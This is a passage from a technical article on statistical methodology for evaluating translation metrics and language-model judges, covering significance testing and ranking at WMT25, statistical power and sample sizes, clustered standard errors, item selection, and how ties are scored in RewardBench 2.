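They credit this idea to Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), who studied when to stop collecting human judgments in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*. Checking for significance repeatedly as data come in raises the risk of a false positive. Wei and colleagues therefore planned three checks and lowered the significance threshold at each from 0.05 to 0.0221. They also abandoned a comparison if its p-value exceeded 0.5. In simulations based on Microsoft's ratings, their procedure needed about 990 judgments per comparison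 to match the power of a fixed sample of 1,200.

WMT's early stopping carries less risk because the data are already complete, so the p-value is fixed and more resamples only estimate it more precisely. If the exact p-value is 0.06, there is about a 1.5% chance that the test stops after the first block of 100 resamples with a falsely significant result. Without early stopping, the full 1,000 resamples would still give an estimate of 0.05 or less about 10% of the time. Borderline results are therefore unreliable with or without early stopping.

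The organisers then convert the test results into ranks. They sort the evaluators by score and give rank 1 to each in turn until one differs significantly from an evaluator already in that rank. The new evaluator starts rank 2, and the procedure repeats from there. This method is greedy, meaning it goes through the list once and never revises an earlier decision.

Suppose evaluators A, B and C score 0.85, 0.84 and 0.83, with the following test results:

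| Comparison | Lead | p-value | Significant at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.01 | 0.17 | no |
| B and C | 0.01 | 0.17 | no |
| A and C | 0.02 | 0.03 | yes |

A and B share rank 1. C differs significantly from A, so it gets rank 2, even though it does not differ significantly from B. Without A, B and C would have shared rank 1. Lavie and colleagues warn that the method can split evaluators in this way, and Thompson and colleagues observed it several times when they ranked evaluators by pairwise accuracy.

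The WMT25 results may contain a case of this. COMET-22 and baseCOMET both have a system-level score of 0.709, but COMET-22 is in cluster 9 and baseCOMET is in cluster 10. The only other member of cluster 9 is MetricX-25, with 0.711, so baseCOMET must have differed significantly from COMET-22, MetricX-25 or both. The ranks do not show which.

No two evaluators with the same rank differed significantly. Two evaluators with different ranks may not have differed significantly either, so readers who want to compare a particular pair need its p-value.

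### Many comparisons at once

The 45 evaluators in WMT25's main system-level ranking form 990 pairs. If all 45 were equally good, a test with a false-positive rate of 5% would report about 50 significant differences. The number could be twice as high with the original PERM-BOTH, which is one-sided. Applying a one-sided test to whichever evaluator leads gives a false-positive rate of about 10% per pair.

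A common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Deutsch and colleagues applied it separately to each metric's comparisons with the others. When they tried a stricter version that covered all comparisons on the same data set and level, only a few more differences lost significance.

Lavie and colleagues mention no such correction for WMT25. With 990 tests, the threshold would be about 0.00005, but 1,000 resamples cannot produce a p-value between zero and 0.001. WMT would need at least 20,000 resamples per pair and could no longer stop resampling as soon as the p-value fell below 0.02. A researcher who has chosen one baseline in advance needs only 44 tests, which puts the threshold at about 0.001.

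### Averages over languages

WMT25 ranks evaluators overall by their average scores over many language pairs, so an evaluator can rank first without being the best for a particular language. On the 14 language pairs with references, GPT-4.1 was in the top system-level cluster and GEMBA-v2 was in the third. On the two without references, GEMBA-v2 was alone in the top cluster with a score of 0.764, and GPT-4.1 was in the second with 0.725.

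The test also treats the language pairs as fixed. A significant lead on the average of 14 language pairs applies to those pairs and may not carry over to a language that WMT did not include. Developers who work with one language need the results for that language, which are based on less data and so separate fewer evaluators.

### New inputs, new systems and new raters

Thompson and colleagues used PERM-INPUTS to compare evaluators, while WMT25 used PERM-BOTH, so their numbers of clusters are not directly comparable. The example with three systems shows why neither test adequately accounts for a change of systems at the system level. Experiments by Shayegh and Kazemi suggest that this matters in practice, because removing a single translation system reordered many evaluators. A researcher can check for this by repeating the ranking with each system left out and reporting which evaluators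 keep their leads.

These tests all leave the human scores unchanged, so an evaluator can also gain a significant lead by sharing the raters' biases. Repeating the tests with WMT25's second set of human ratings would be a useful check.

### Tie calibration inside the test

Tie calibration complicates significance testing because $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$ depends on a threshold $\epsilon$ fitted to the data. Lavie and colleagues do not state whether they refitted $\epsilon$ for every resample. WMT's organisers ran the analysis with *mt_metrics_eval*, a toolkit by George Foster. Its documentation has an example for tie-calibrated accuracy that selects a permutation test called "pairs" but switches significance testing off to save time, so it doesn't settle whether $\epsilon$ was refitted.

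If the test swaps the scores of single outputs between evaluators A and B, as PERM-BOTH does, about half of the pairs in the resulting mixed table combine a score from A with a score from B. Neither evaluator's original $\epsilon$ suits such a table, so the researcher would have to fit a new one each time. Mixing would also break most of the ties of an evaluator with coarse scores, because its round numbers would rarely match the other evaluator's decimals. The mixed tables could then have a different share of ties from either original table, and the p-value would partly reflect that difference.

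Alternatively, the researcher could calibrate each evaluator once, mark every pair as right or wrong, and swap only these marks. This is much faster and keeps each evaluator's ties intact, but it treats $\epsilon$ as known when it is an estimate. That matters little with as many pairs as WMT usually has, but with a few hundred, the best threshold could change noticeably between samples. A bootstrap that resamples whole inputs and refits $\epsilon$ for both evaluators each time would account for this uncertainty without mixing their scores.

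## How many items, systems and labels a comparison needs

When a test finds no significant difference between two evaluators, they may be equally good, or the gold set may be too small to show which is better. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a test can detect with that power.

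*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 65% of all people prefer one dialogue system to another. A study that asks 100 people has more than an 80% chance of finding a significant preference, but a study that asks 25 has only about a 30% chance.

### Two evaluators judged on the same items

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of independent items needed to compare two language models, and it works equally well for two evaluators:

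$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\, V}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the true difference between the average scores and $V$ is the variance of the difference on a single item. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85.

If each result is simply right or wrong, the difference on an item is 1 when only evaluator A is right, −1 when only B is right, and 0 otherwise. Its variance is $d - \delta^2$, where $d$ is the share of items on which exactly one evaluator is right. Since $\delta^2$ is usually tiny, the formula becomes:

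$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

| Share of items on which exactly one is right ($d$) | 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7,900 | 2,000 | 310 |
| 0.2 | 15,700 | 3,900 | 630 |
| 0.4 | 31,400 | 7,900 | 1,260 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of items needed, which also depends on $d$. In the earlier example, where the evaluators were 78% and 75% accurate, $d$ was 0.09 when their mistakes overlapped and 0.36 when they were independent. Detecting the gap takes about 790 items in the first case and 3,100 in the second, so 1,000 items are enough only if the mistakes overlap.

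Researchers can often estimate $d$ before they collect any labels. If both evaluators must pick one of two outputs, exactly one of them is right whenever they pick differently, so $d$ is the share of items on which they disagree. If they can also declare ties, they can disagree and both be wrong, so $d$ may be smaller than that share.

A small gold set also exaggerates the differences it detects. With 1,000 items, $d = 0.2$ and a true gap of 2 points, the test has only 29% power. An observed gap must reach about 2.8 points to be significant, and the significant gaps average 3.7 points, almost twice the true value.

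Card and colleagues found many underpowered comparisons when they examined GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. For the three smallest test sets, the average improvement papers claimed was smaller than the minimum detectable difference. On MRPC, for example, which has 1,725 items, the average claimed improvement was 0.63 points, while the minimum detectable difference was 1.62. They estimated that only 46% of the published comparisons they collected had adequate power.

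Comparing many evaluators requires even more items. With a Bonferroni correction for 44 comparisons against one baseline, each comparison needs about twice as many items for the same power.

### The cost of noisy labels

Independent label errors at a rate $e$ shrink the measured accuracy gap to $1-2e$ times its true size. If $d$ stays the same, detecting the gap takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many items. At $e = 0.2$ this factor is 2.8, which raises the number of items needed to detect a 5-point gap from 630 to about 1,700.

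This approximation is probably optimistic. Only the items on which the evaluators disagree affect the comparison, and these are likely to include many close pairs with unreliable labels. If 20% of all labels are wrong but 35% of the labels on those items are wrong, the factor is 11.

Language-model judges add noise when they answer the same question differently on different runs. Repeated runs reduce this noise without new human labels. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Researchers should average the right-or-wrong results over the runs, because taking a majority vote among the judge's verdicts would create a different evaluator, which may be more accurate than a single run.

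### Why pairs are not independent observations

The sample-size formula assumes independent items, but the pairs in a WMT data set overlap. Fourteen systems form 91 pairs, and each system appears in 13 of them, so an evaluator that badly overrates one system can get up to 13 pairs wrong from that one error. A fifteenth system would add 14 pairs, all of which include that system. Even if the 91 pairs were independent, the minimum detectable difference in pairwise accuracy at $d = 0.2$ would be 13 percentage points.

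At the segment level, pairs that share an input are correlated too. For such data, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which economists and other social scientists use for grouped data. For a difference between two evaluators, the formula is:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\left(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar{s})\right)^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the difference in results on pair $i$, $\bar{s}$ is the average difference, and each cluster $c$ contains all the pairs from one input. The formula sums the deviations from $\bar{s}$ within each input before squaring. If the deviations are unrelated, they tend to cancel out and the result is close to the ordinary standard error, but if they all have the same sign, the sum and the standard error are large.

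In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, A alone was right on 60 and B alone on 30, so A led by 3 percentage points, with an ordinary standard error of 0.9. If those pairs came from 100 inputs, and all ten pairs from each input had the same result, the clustered standard error would be 3.0 points, as large as the lead.

Real data fall between these extremes. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks:

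| Benchmark | What forms a cluster | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | one maths problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

A ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's questions provide only about one-ninth of the information that the same number of independent questions would. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements clustered errors, paired comparisons and power calculations for language-model evaluations. Its documentation attributes Miller's factor of three to repeated answers to the same question, but Miller measured it on questions that share a passage.

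Under a standard rule from survey sampling, $n$ pairs grouped into clusters of $m$ are equivalent to $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent pairs, where $\rho$ is the average correlation between two pairs in the same cluster. The WMT22 English–German data has about 120,000 by-item pairs, 91 for each input. They would be equivalent to about 22,000 independent pairs if the correlation were 0.05, and about 6,300 if it were 0.2. These correlations are assumptions, but the results show that even a small correlation can greatly reduce the effective number of pairs when clusters are large.

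Clustering by input does not account for the choice of systems. Each pair compares two systems, so the pairs cannot be split into separate clusters by system. Researchers need to resample or leave out whole systems instead.

### More inputs or more systems

Which kind of data to add depends on where an evaluator's errors come from. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) divides the errors of translation metrics into three parts. Noise comes from human rankings based on too few judgments. Variance comes from calculating the metric on a limited test set. Bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited judgments and test data, because the metric scores the wrong system higher.

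One study used 1,324 pairs of systems that translated into English at WMT between 2016 and 2019, and simulated repeated evaluations by drawing from the data with replacement. The table shows how much each part contributed to the share of pairs that a metric ordered wrongly. TER counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference.

| Metric | Observed error | Noise | Bias | Variance |
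|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 10.2% | 0.3 | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| chrF | 12.4% | 1.0 | 10.5 | 0.9 |
| BLEU | 14.1% | 0.8 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| TER | 18.4% | 0.2 | 17.3 | 0.9 |

Noise in the human rankings would have given even a perfect evaluator an observed error of about 5%, but it added at most 1 percentage point to the metrics' errors. Most of the noise affected pairs on which the metrics were also unreliable, and when a metric is right only half the time, wrong labels hide about as many of its errors as they add.

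Running these metrics on more inputs would therefore have improved them very little. Adding human-scored inputs makes the human ranking more reliable, but a metric's bias can differ from one pair of systems to the next, so more systems are needed to measure how often it ranks a pair incorrectly. Suppose an evaluator's averages correlate with the human averages at 0.9. Under the Fisher transformation, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 0.97 with 14 systems and from 0.79 to 0.95 with 28, however many inputs went into each average.

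Wei and Jia treat human scores as unbiased but highly variable, so a metric with a small bias can be more accurate than a small human study. BERTScore ordered systems about as accurately as 600 human judgments per system. This comparison relies on the assumption that the raters, who were crowdworkers and researchers, were unbiased. That assumption is doubtful because Freitag and colleagues found that professional MQM raters ranked systems very differently from WMT's original raters.

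Wei and Jia also calculated that detecting a 1-point difference between systems on a scale from 0 to 100 would take at least 10,000 human judgments, even if annotators gave every translation its correct score, because translations vary in quality. WMT had collected about 1,300 to 5,600 judgments per system, too few to order the five best Chinese–English systems of 2019 reliably, because they were less than 3 points apart.

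### One rating per item or several

A team with a fixed annotation budget can rate many items once or fewer items several times. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, compared these options for ranking translation systems. They collected almost 140,000 MQM segment ratings of English–German and English–Chinese translations from WMT22, with three professional raters per document. They then sampled from these ratings to simulate many smaller studies with different designs.

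Riley and colleagues' measure, stable ranking probability, compares one simulated study with another of the same design. The pair of studies counts as stable if every significant difference in the first has the same direction in the second, even if it is not significant there. They chose this strict rule because most correlation measures mainly reflect system pairs that are easy to separate.

They recommend one rating per item and as many different items as the budget allows. They also advise giving all outputs for an input to the same rater and dividing the work equally among raters. Raters' rankings agree more when many items are combined. In English–Chinese, two raters' rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.29 on a single document and 0.85 over all the documents they shared.

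The recommendation for single ratings follows from how the two sources of variation add up. Let $\sigma_q^2$ be the variance in quality between items and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance of a rater's random error. With $B$ ratings in total and $k$ ratings per item, the variance of the average score is:

$$\frac{k\,\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_r^2}{B}$$

The variance from raters depends only on the total number of ratings. For a fixed total, the variance from items grows with $k$, the number of ratings per item, because more ratings per item leave fewer items, so $k = 1$ gives the lowest overall variance.

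The same holds for labels on pairs. Suppose two evaluators are 5 points apart, $d$ is 0.2, and each label is wrong 20% of the time. With one label per pair, researchers need about 1,700 pairs and as many labels. A majority vote of three independent raters lowers the error rate to 10.4% and the number of pairs to about 1,000, but requires about 3,000 labels.

Card and colleagues recommend more raters per item as well as more items. This doesn't conflict with the advice of Riley and colleagues, who keep the total number of ratings fixed, while Card and colleagues consider increasing it. In their survey of human evaluations at EMNLP 2019, a conference on language processing, Card and colleagues found that 69% of experiments used 100 items or fewer and 57% collected three ratings per item. In their simulations with typical variation between raters and items, three raters and 100 items could reliably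 detect only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Several ratings per item make sense when items are scarce, for example because experts must write the prompts, or when researchers need to find unreliable raters. *STABLEVAL* (2026) models each annotator's reliability and carries the remaining uncertainty into the scores of the AI agents it ranks. It measures stability by how much the ranking changes when some annotators are left out.

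### Choosing which items to label

Some items reveal more than others. If all systems produce the same translation of a sentence, rating it cannot help to rank them. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, tested several ways to find informative items before anyone labels them:

- Select the items with the lowest average metric score, which are probably difficult.
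- Select the items on which metric scores vary most between systems.
- Fit a model from educational testing, item response theory, which estimates how difficult each item is and how well it separates strong systems from weak ones.
- Select the items on which the systems' outputs differ most from one another.

Tests of these methods used nine language pairs from WMT23 and selected between 5% and 50% of the items. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) measured how closely the human ranking of systems on the selected items matched the ranking on the full set. Selecting by output diversity worked best, while selecting by the average or variance of metric scores was only slightly better than random selection.

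The saving was moderate, as Zouhar and colleagues report that their methods needed 70% as many annotations as random selection to match its result. Their abstract makes the stronger claim that the methods matched the result on the entire data set.

WMT25 used the diversity method to choose the half of the inputs that raters scored, and Lavie and colleagues used chrF to measure how similar the translations were. This avoided spending money on identical or nearly identical translations, but also changed what the gold set measures.

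Selecting the inputs whose translations vary most lowers the tie rate, because similar translations are more likely to receive the same score. Suppose humans would tie 60% of pairs on the less varied half of the inputs and 20% on the more varied half, or 40% overall. On the full set, an evaluator with no information does better by tying every pair (40% correct) than by guessing an order (30%). On the selected half, tying every pair is correct only 20% of the time, and guessing 40%. The selection therefore puts evaluators with coarse scores at a disadvantage under $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$, even though their judgments have not changed.

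The results also apply only to the kind of input selected. A developer whose users mostly submit routine sentences may care how often an evaluator gives different scores to equally good translations, which is best tested on inputs whose translations are similar. If researchers select items at random with known probabilities, they can correct the averages by giving more weight to underrepresented types of items. They cannot do this after a strict cut-off, because the excluded half has no labels. Labelling a small random sample from that half would solve the problem.

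Selecting items can also favour certain evaluators. If researchers choose the items on which MetricX scores vary most, they may leave out items with errors that MetricX cannot detect. Similarly, WMT25's use of chrF to select inputs might have favoured those whose translations differ in wording, and so helped chrF, which came second at the segment level. Confirming this would require labels for the excluded inputs, which the published results do not include.

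### Combining human labels with evaluator scores

Evaluators can also reduce the number of human labels needed to compare two systems. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapt a statistical method called prediction-powered inference for this purpose. Humans score both systems on $L$ inputs, and an evaluator scores them on the same inputs and on $U$ others. If $\bar{h}_L$ is system A's average lead in the human scores, and $\bar{m}_L$ and $\bar{m}_U$ are its average leads in the evaluator's scores on the two sets of inputs, the estimated lead is:

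$$\hat{\delta} = \bar{h}_L + \lambda\,(\bar{m}_U - \bar{m}_L)$$

Suppose A leads by 2 points in the human scores on 100 inputs. The evaluator gives A a lead of 5 points on those inputs and 4 points on 900 others, which suggests that the labelled inputs happened to favour A. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate falls to $2 - 0.5 \times (5 - 4) = 1.5$ points. If the evaluator overrates A by the same amount everywhere, the error cancels when 4 is subtracted from 5, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$.

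The best $\lambda$ depends on how closely the evaluator's score differences follow the human ones. If their correlation is $r$, the method reduces the variance of the human estimate by a fraction $r^2\,U/(L+U)$. When there are far more unlabelled than labelled inputs, this is approximately $r^2$, and the number of human labels needed falls by the same fraction. With a correlation of 0.5, the method therefore needs about 25% fewer human labels.

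Gao and colleagues turn this saving into a meta-metric, the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio (PPSR). They calculate $r^2$ across inputs for each pair of systems and average the results over all pairs. Like Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), PPSR needs no threshold for ties.

They tested the method on six WMT data sets from 2022 to 2024, with 20 to 200 labelled inputs and 800 unlabelled ones. Combining human scores with those of a MetricX model consistently gave more power than human scores alone. The 95% confidence intervals based only on GEMBA contained the true difference about 30% of the time, while those that combined human and automatic scores did so close to 95% of the time. With few labels, the standard test based on a normal distribution could produce too many false positives, and a permutation test was more reliable.

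Scoring both systems on the same inputs also reduced the variance of the human estimate. With separate inputs, it would have been 16% to 18% higher in the two WMT23 data sets and 128% to 181% higher in the three from WMT22.

PPSR separated more pairs of evaluators than SPA did in every data set. In WMT23 Japanese–English, 500 of the 595 pairs differed significantly under PPSR, compared with 338 under SPA. PPSR's rankings also changed less when Gao and colleagues used fewer inputs. These tests kept the systems fixed, so they do not show how well the rankings would hold for new systems.

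A high PPSR does not mean that an evaluator can replace human raters. Because the correlation is squared, an evaluator that reverses every human preference can score as well as one that matches them all. Adding 20 points to every translation by one system leaves an evaluator's PPSR unchanged, although the evaluator may then rank that system far too high. Gao and colleagues warn against reading PPSR as a measure of agreement. PPSR's rankings are more similar to PDP's than to those of other system-level measures.

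Noisy human labels limit how many labels an evaluator can save. In the earlier example where noise kept a perfect evaluator's PDP at about 0.69, its PPSR would be about 0.48. The evaluator removes the uncertainty that comes from which inputs were labelled, but the raters' random errors remain, so researchers would still need about half of the human labels. Gao and colleagues do not model disagreement between raters separately, and they have tested the method only on translation.

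## Ties and close pairs in reward model and judge benchmarks

Benchmarks for reward models and language-model judges have a simpler format than WMT's data. Each prompt usually comes with one "chosen" response, which the benchmark's makers consider correct or better, and one or more "rejected" responses. The score is accuracy, the share of prompts on which the evaluator ranks the chosen response first.

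*RewardBench* (2024), the most widely used of these benchmarks, has one rejected response per prompt. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 harder prompts in six domains. In five of the domains, each prompt has three rejected responses, so an evaluator guessing at random scores 25% instead of 50%.

These five domains have no human ties because Malik and colleagues kept only prompts with a clear winner. In the factuality domain, for example, two language models checked the responses, and the roughly 30% of prompts on which the models disagreed were discarded. Without human ties, $\mathrm{acc}_{eq}$ is just the share of correctly ordered pairs, and tie calibration has no effect because the best threshold is always zero.

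Evaluators can still tie, although reward models rarely do. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page covers 188 evaluators, and about 2% of their item-level results are fractional because of ties. Judges that rate responses from 1 to 10 tie far more often, so the rule for handling ties can determine their ranking.

### How much credit a tie earns

Suppose a judge rates four responses 8, 8, 5 and 3, and the first response is correct. The judge scores 0 if the correct response must be rated above all the others, 0.5 if tied responses share the credit, and 1 if the scoring program picks the first response with the highest rating.

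Choosing the first response with the highest rating makes the score depend on the order of the responses. If the wrong response rated 8 came first, the same ratings would score 0. According to Lail and Markham, the correct response always comes first in the RewardBench 2 data, so a judge that rated every response 10 would score 100% under this rule, 25% if tied responses shared credit, and 0% if the correct response had to be rated strictly highest.

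For pairs without human ties, the usual rules are the ones that WMT tried between 2010 and 2014, written here as accuracies.

| Treatment of the evaluator's ties | Accuracy | Equivalent version of tau |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | $C/(C+D+T_m)$ | $\tau_{10}$ |
| Give half credit | $(C+\frac{1}{2}T_m)/(C+D+T_m)$ | $\tau_{14}$ |
| Leave out | $C/(C+D)$ | $\tau_{13}$ |

*RewardBench* counts a pair as correct only if the chosen response scores higher, so a tie is an error. When a judge rates responses separately, Malik and colleagues give 0.5 for a two-way tie, 0.33 for a three-way tie and 0.25 for a four-way tie. They also tested each judge by showing it all four responses and asking for the best one, which avoids ties, and reported whichever method gave the higher score. Scores for two judges on the same leaderboard may therefore come from different methods.

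In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) used RewardBench 2's rating prompt but counted every tie as wrong, to avoid rewarding judges that fail to distinguish between responses. They tried to improve GPT-5.4's accuracy by averaging eight ratings per response and by adding a one-sentence criterion for each domain to the prompt. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures, assuming that their tie rate counts ties for first place.

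| Ratings per response | Correct | Tied | Wrong without a tie | Accuracy if ties are left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 71.7% | 20.4% | 7.9% | 90.1% |
| One, with criterion | 74.7% | 17.4% | 7.9% | 90.4% |
| Eight | 81.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% | 85.3% |
| Eight, with criterion | 83.6% | 3.2% | 13.2% | 86.4% |

Averaging eight ratings raised accuracy by 9.8 points under the strict rule, but would have lowered it by almost 5 points if ties were excluded. Averaging broke most of the ties, and more of them became correct answers than errors, but the share of outright errors nearly doubled. The added criterion reduced ties without increasing errors.

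If tied responses shared credit, most of the gain from averaging could disappear. If every tie were between the correct response and one other, a single rating would score 81.9% and the average of eight ratings 83.8%. Breaking the ties at random would also give 81.9% on average, without any extra ratings. These are upper limits, because some ties probably involve three responses or only wrong ones.

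Judges that compare responses directly can also produce ties. *Open Rubric System* (2026) runs its judge on each pair twice, once in each order, and records a tie if the verdicts conflict. A judge that always prefers the first response would tie on every pair. It would score 0% if ties count as errors, 50% if they get half credit, and have no score if they are left out. On RewardBench 2, the same system records a win only if the chosen response beats every rejected one, a loss if any rejected response beats it, and a tie otherwise.

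### Why accuracy without ties is not comparable

*SESSE* (Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef, 2026) replaces a judge's overall verdict with many small questions derived from the judge's earlier mistakes. The judge answers each question with A, B or "not applicable", and the response with more votes wins. Pairs with equal votes count as ties, and the accuracy calculation excludes them.

Lee and colleagues tested three judges on 1,000 pairs from *RewardBench*. The last two columns recalculate their results under the other rules.

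| Judge | Tied | Ties left out (published) | Half credit | Ties count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 21.3% | 66.3% | 62.8% | 52.2% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 2.6% | 82.0% | 81.2% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5% | 93.3% | 91.8% | 90.0% |

Qwen's published accuracy is 16 points lower than Flash Lite's, and the gap grows to 28 points if ties count as wrong. The published accuracies are not comparable because each judge was scored on a different set of pairs, about 790 for Qwen and 970 for each Gemini model.

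The missing pairs also tend to be harder. Lee and colleagues asked the same judges for an ordinary overall verdict on every pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 94.5% of the pairs that SESSE had decided but on 69.5% of those it had tied. For Qwen, the figures were 69.8% and 66.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Qwen's ties therefore seem to come more from its weakness as a judge than from the difficulty of the pairs.

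The rule for scoring ties changes the order in one of the paper's main comparisons. Lee and colleagues place SESSE with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scores 93.3%, in the same range as RISE-Judge, which was trained specifically for evaluation and scores 92.7%. With half credit for ties, SESSE would score 91.8%, behind RISE-Judge. Neither gap is large enough to be statistically significant with 1,000 pairs.

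Lee and colleagues also use McNemar's test to compare SESSE with the same judge's ordinary verdict. This comparison is fairer because both methods are scored on the same pairs, but it excludes the pairs on which SESSE reached no decision. Reporting the tie rate next to the accuracy lets readers recalculate the result under another rule, as in the table.

### Several correct answers to one prompt

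Ties, the sixth domain of RewardBench 2, tests whether an evaluator treats equally good answers alike. Each of its 102 prompts has several correct answers; "Name a color of the rainbow", for example, has seven. Some prompts have more than 20 responses, according to the benchmark's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, so judges have to rate each response separately.

The score combines two conditions. Let $c$ be the scores of the correct answers to a prompt and $w$ the scores of the wrong ones.

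- Order: every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, so $\min c > \max w$.
- Margin: the gap between the worst correct answer and the best wrong one is larger than the spread among the correct answers, so $\min c - \max w > \max c - \min c$.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) gives the weights as 0.6 for the order condition, which it calls accuracy, and 0.4 for the margin condition.

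Suppose the correct answers score 2.1, 1.8 and 1.2 and the best wrong answer scores 0.9. The order condition holds because 1.2 is greater than 0.9. The margin condition fails because the gap between those two scores is 0.3, which is smaller than the 0.9 spread among the correct answers. The prompt therefore receives 0.6. If the best wrong answer had scored 0.2, the gap would be 1.0 and the prompt would receive full credit.

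An evaluator that meets the margin condition always meets the order condition too, because the spread cannot be negative. Each prompt therefore earns 0, 0.6 or 1. An evaluator can total 80% by meeting both conditions on 80% of the prompts and neither on the rest, or by meeting the order condition on every prompt and the margin condition on only half of them.

With three correct and three wrong answers, random scores meet the order condition only one time in 20. Coarse ratings are a handicap in the other five domains but not in this one. A judge that gives every correct answer a 9 and the highest-rated wrong answer an 8 meets both conditions.

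The margin condition also depends on an evaluator's scale, whereas accuracy in the other domains depends only on the order of the scores. In the example, the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-10(x-1.05)})$ turns the correct scores into about 1.00, 1.00 and 0.82 and the wrong one into 0.18. The order stays the same, but the gap is now 0.64 and the spread 0.18, so the margin condition holds. A developer could gain from this only if one such function worked for most prompts.

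### What the margin condition allows

Malik and colleagues included the margin condition so that training pushes a language model towards correct answers more strongly than towards one particular correct answer. *Discretizing Reward Models* objects that the condition still allows large score differences between equally good answers, as long as the wrong answers score much lower.

The objection matters because common training methods compare each reward with a baseline. GRPO, for example, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the model samples only the three correct answers above, their rewards of 2.1, 1.8 and 1.2 become about 1.07, 0.27 and −1.34. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the third less likely, although both are correct.

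Only equal rewards remove the unwanted preference, because normalisation undoes any shrinking of the differences. Rewards of 2.021, 2.018 and 2.012 would produce exactly the same values after normalisation, even though the spread is a hundred times smaller and the margin condition would be much easier to meet.

*Discretizing Reward Models* therefore groups similar rewards into clusters. This increased the margin between correct and wrong answers for three of the four reward models tested. For all four, it also improved the average of two new measures, one of how well a model separates good responses from bad ones and one of how well it avoids separating equally good ones. Tie calibration could serve a similar purpose on this subset because its gold labels do contain ties.

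Developers of judges can also write the scoring rule into the prompt. Under the starting instructions for RewardBench 2 in *Reflective Context Learning* (2026), the judge should keep the scores of several valid answers close together and reserve larger gaps for wrong ones. This is sensible advice, but the margin condition also rewards it. A higher benchmark score may therefore mean that the judge followed the instruction rather than became better at recognising correct answers.

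### How the subset changes the ranking

The final RewardBench 2 score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. The 102 Ties prompts are 5.5% of the benchmark but determine a sixth of the score, and each one counts almost five times as much as a prompt in the largest domain. A Ties score of 80% has a 95% confidence interval that extends up to 8 points in either direction.

The next table recalculates the average without this subset. The ranks in brackets are among the 21 leading evaluators that Malik and colleagues list.

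| Evaluator | Published average | Ties | Average without Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 (1) | 81.2 | 84.7 (1) |
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B | 80.5 (3) | 90.6 | 78.5 (5) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.4 (6) | 72.9 | 79.5 (3) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 (joint 9) | 83.7 | 75.0 (12) |
| Malik and colleagues' Llama 3.1 70B | 76.1 (11) | 88.3 | 73.6 (16) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4 (14) | 67.2 | 77.0 (joint 8) |

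First place does not change, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet rises six places and overtakes Claude Opus 4. The reward model that Malik and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 70B drops five places.

Scores on the Ties subset also depend strongly on training data. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models from Qwen 2.5 7B, each on a different preference data set, and the models scored 62.4 and 56.0 on Ties. A model trained on both sets scored 87.6, while scores in the other domains changed much less or stayed within the range of the two separate models.

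Some later studies leave the subset out. Lail and Markham exclude it because its scoring differs, and they report results on 1,753 prompts. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also reports only the other five domains. Its judge has to pick a single best response, which does not suit prompts with several correct ones. Readers should therefore check how many domains a RewardBench 2 average covers. For the evaluators in the table, leaving out the subset changes the average by up to 2.5 points, which is more than first place's lead over second.

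### Accuracy on close pairs

Most of these benchmarks record which response is better but not by how much, so researchers cannot break accuracy down by the size of the human preference. Some preference data sets do record whether one response is slightly or much better, which would allow this breakdown. The available evidence on close pairs is indirect.

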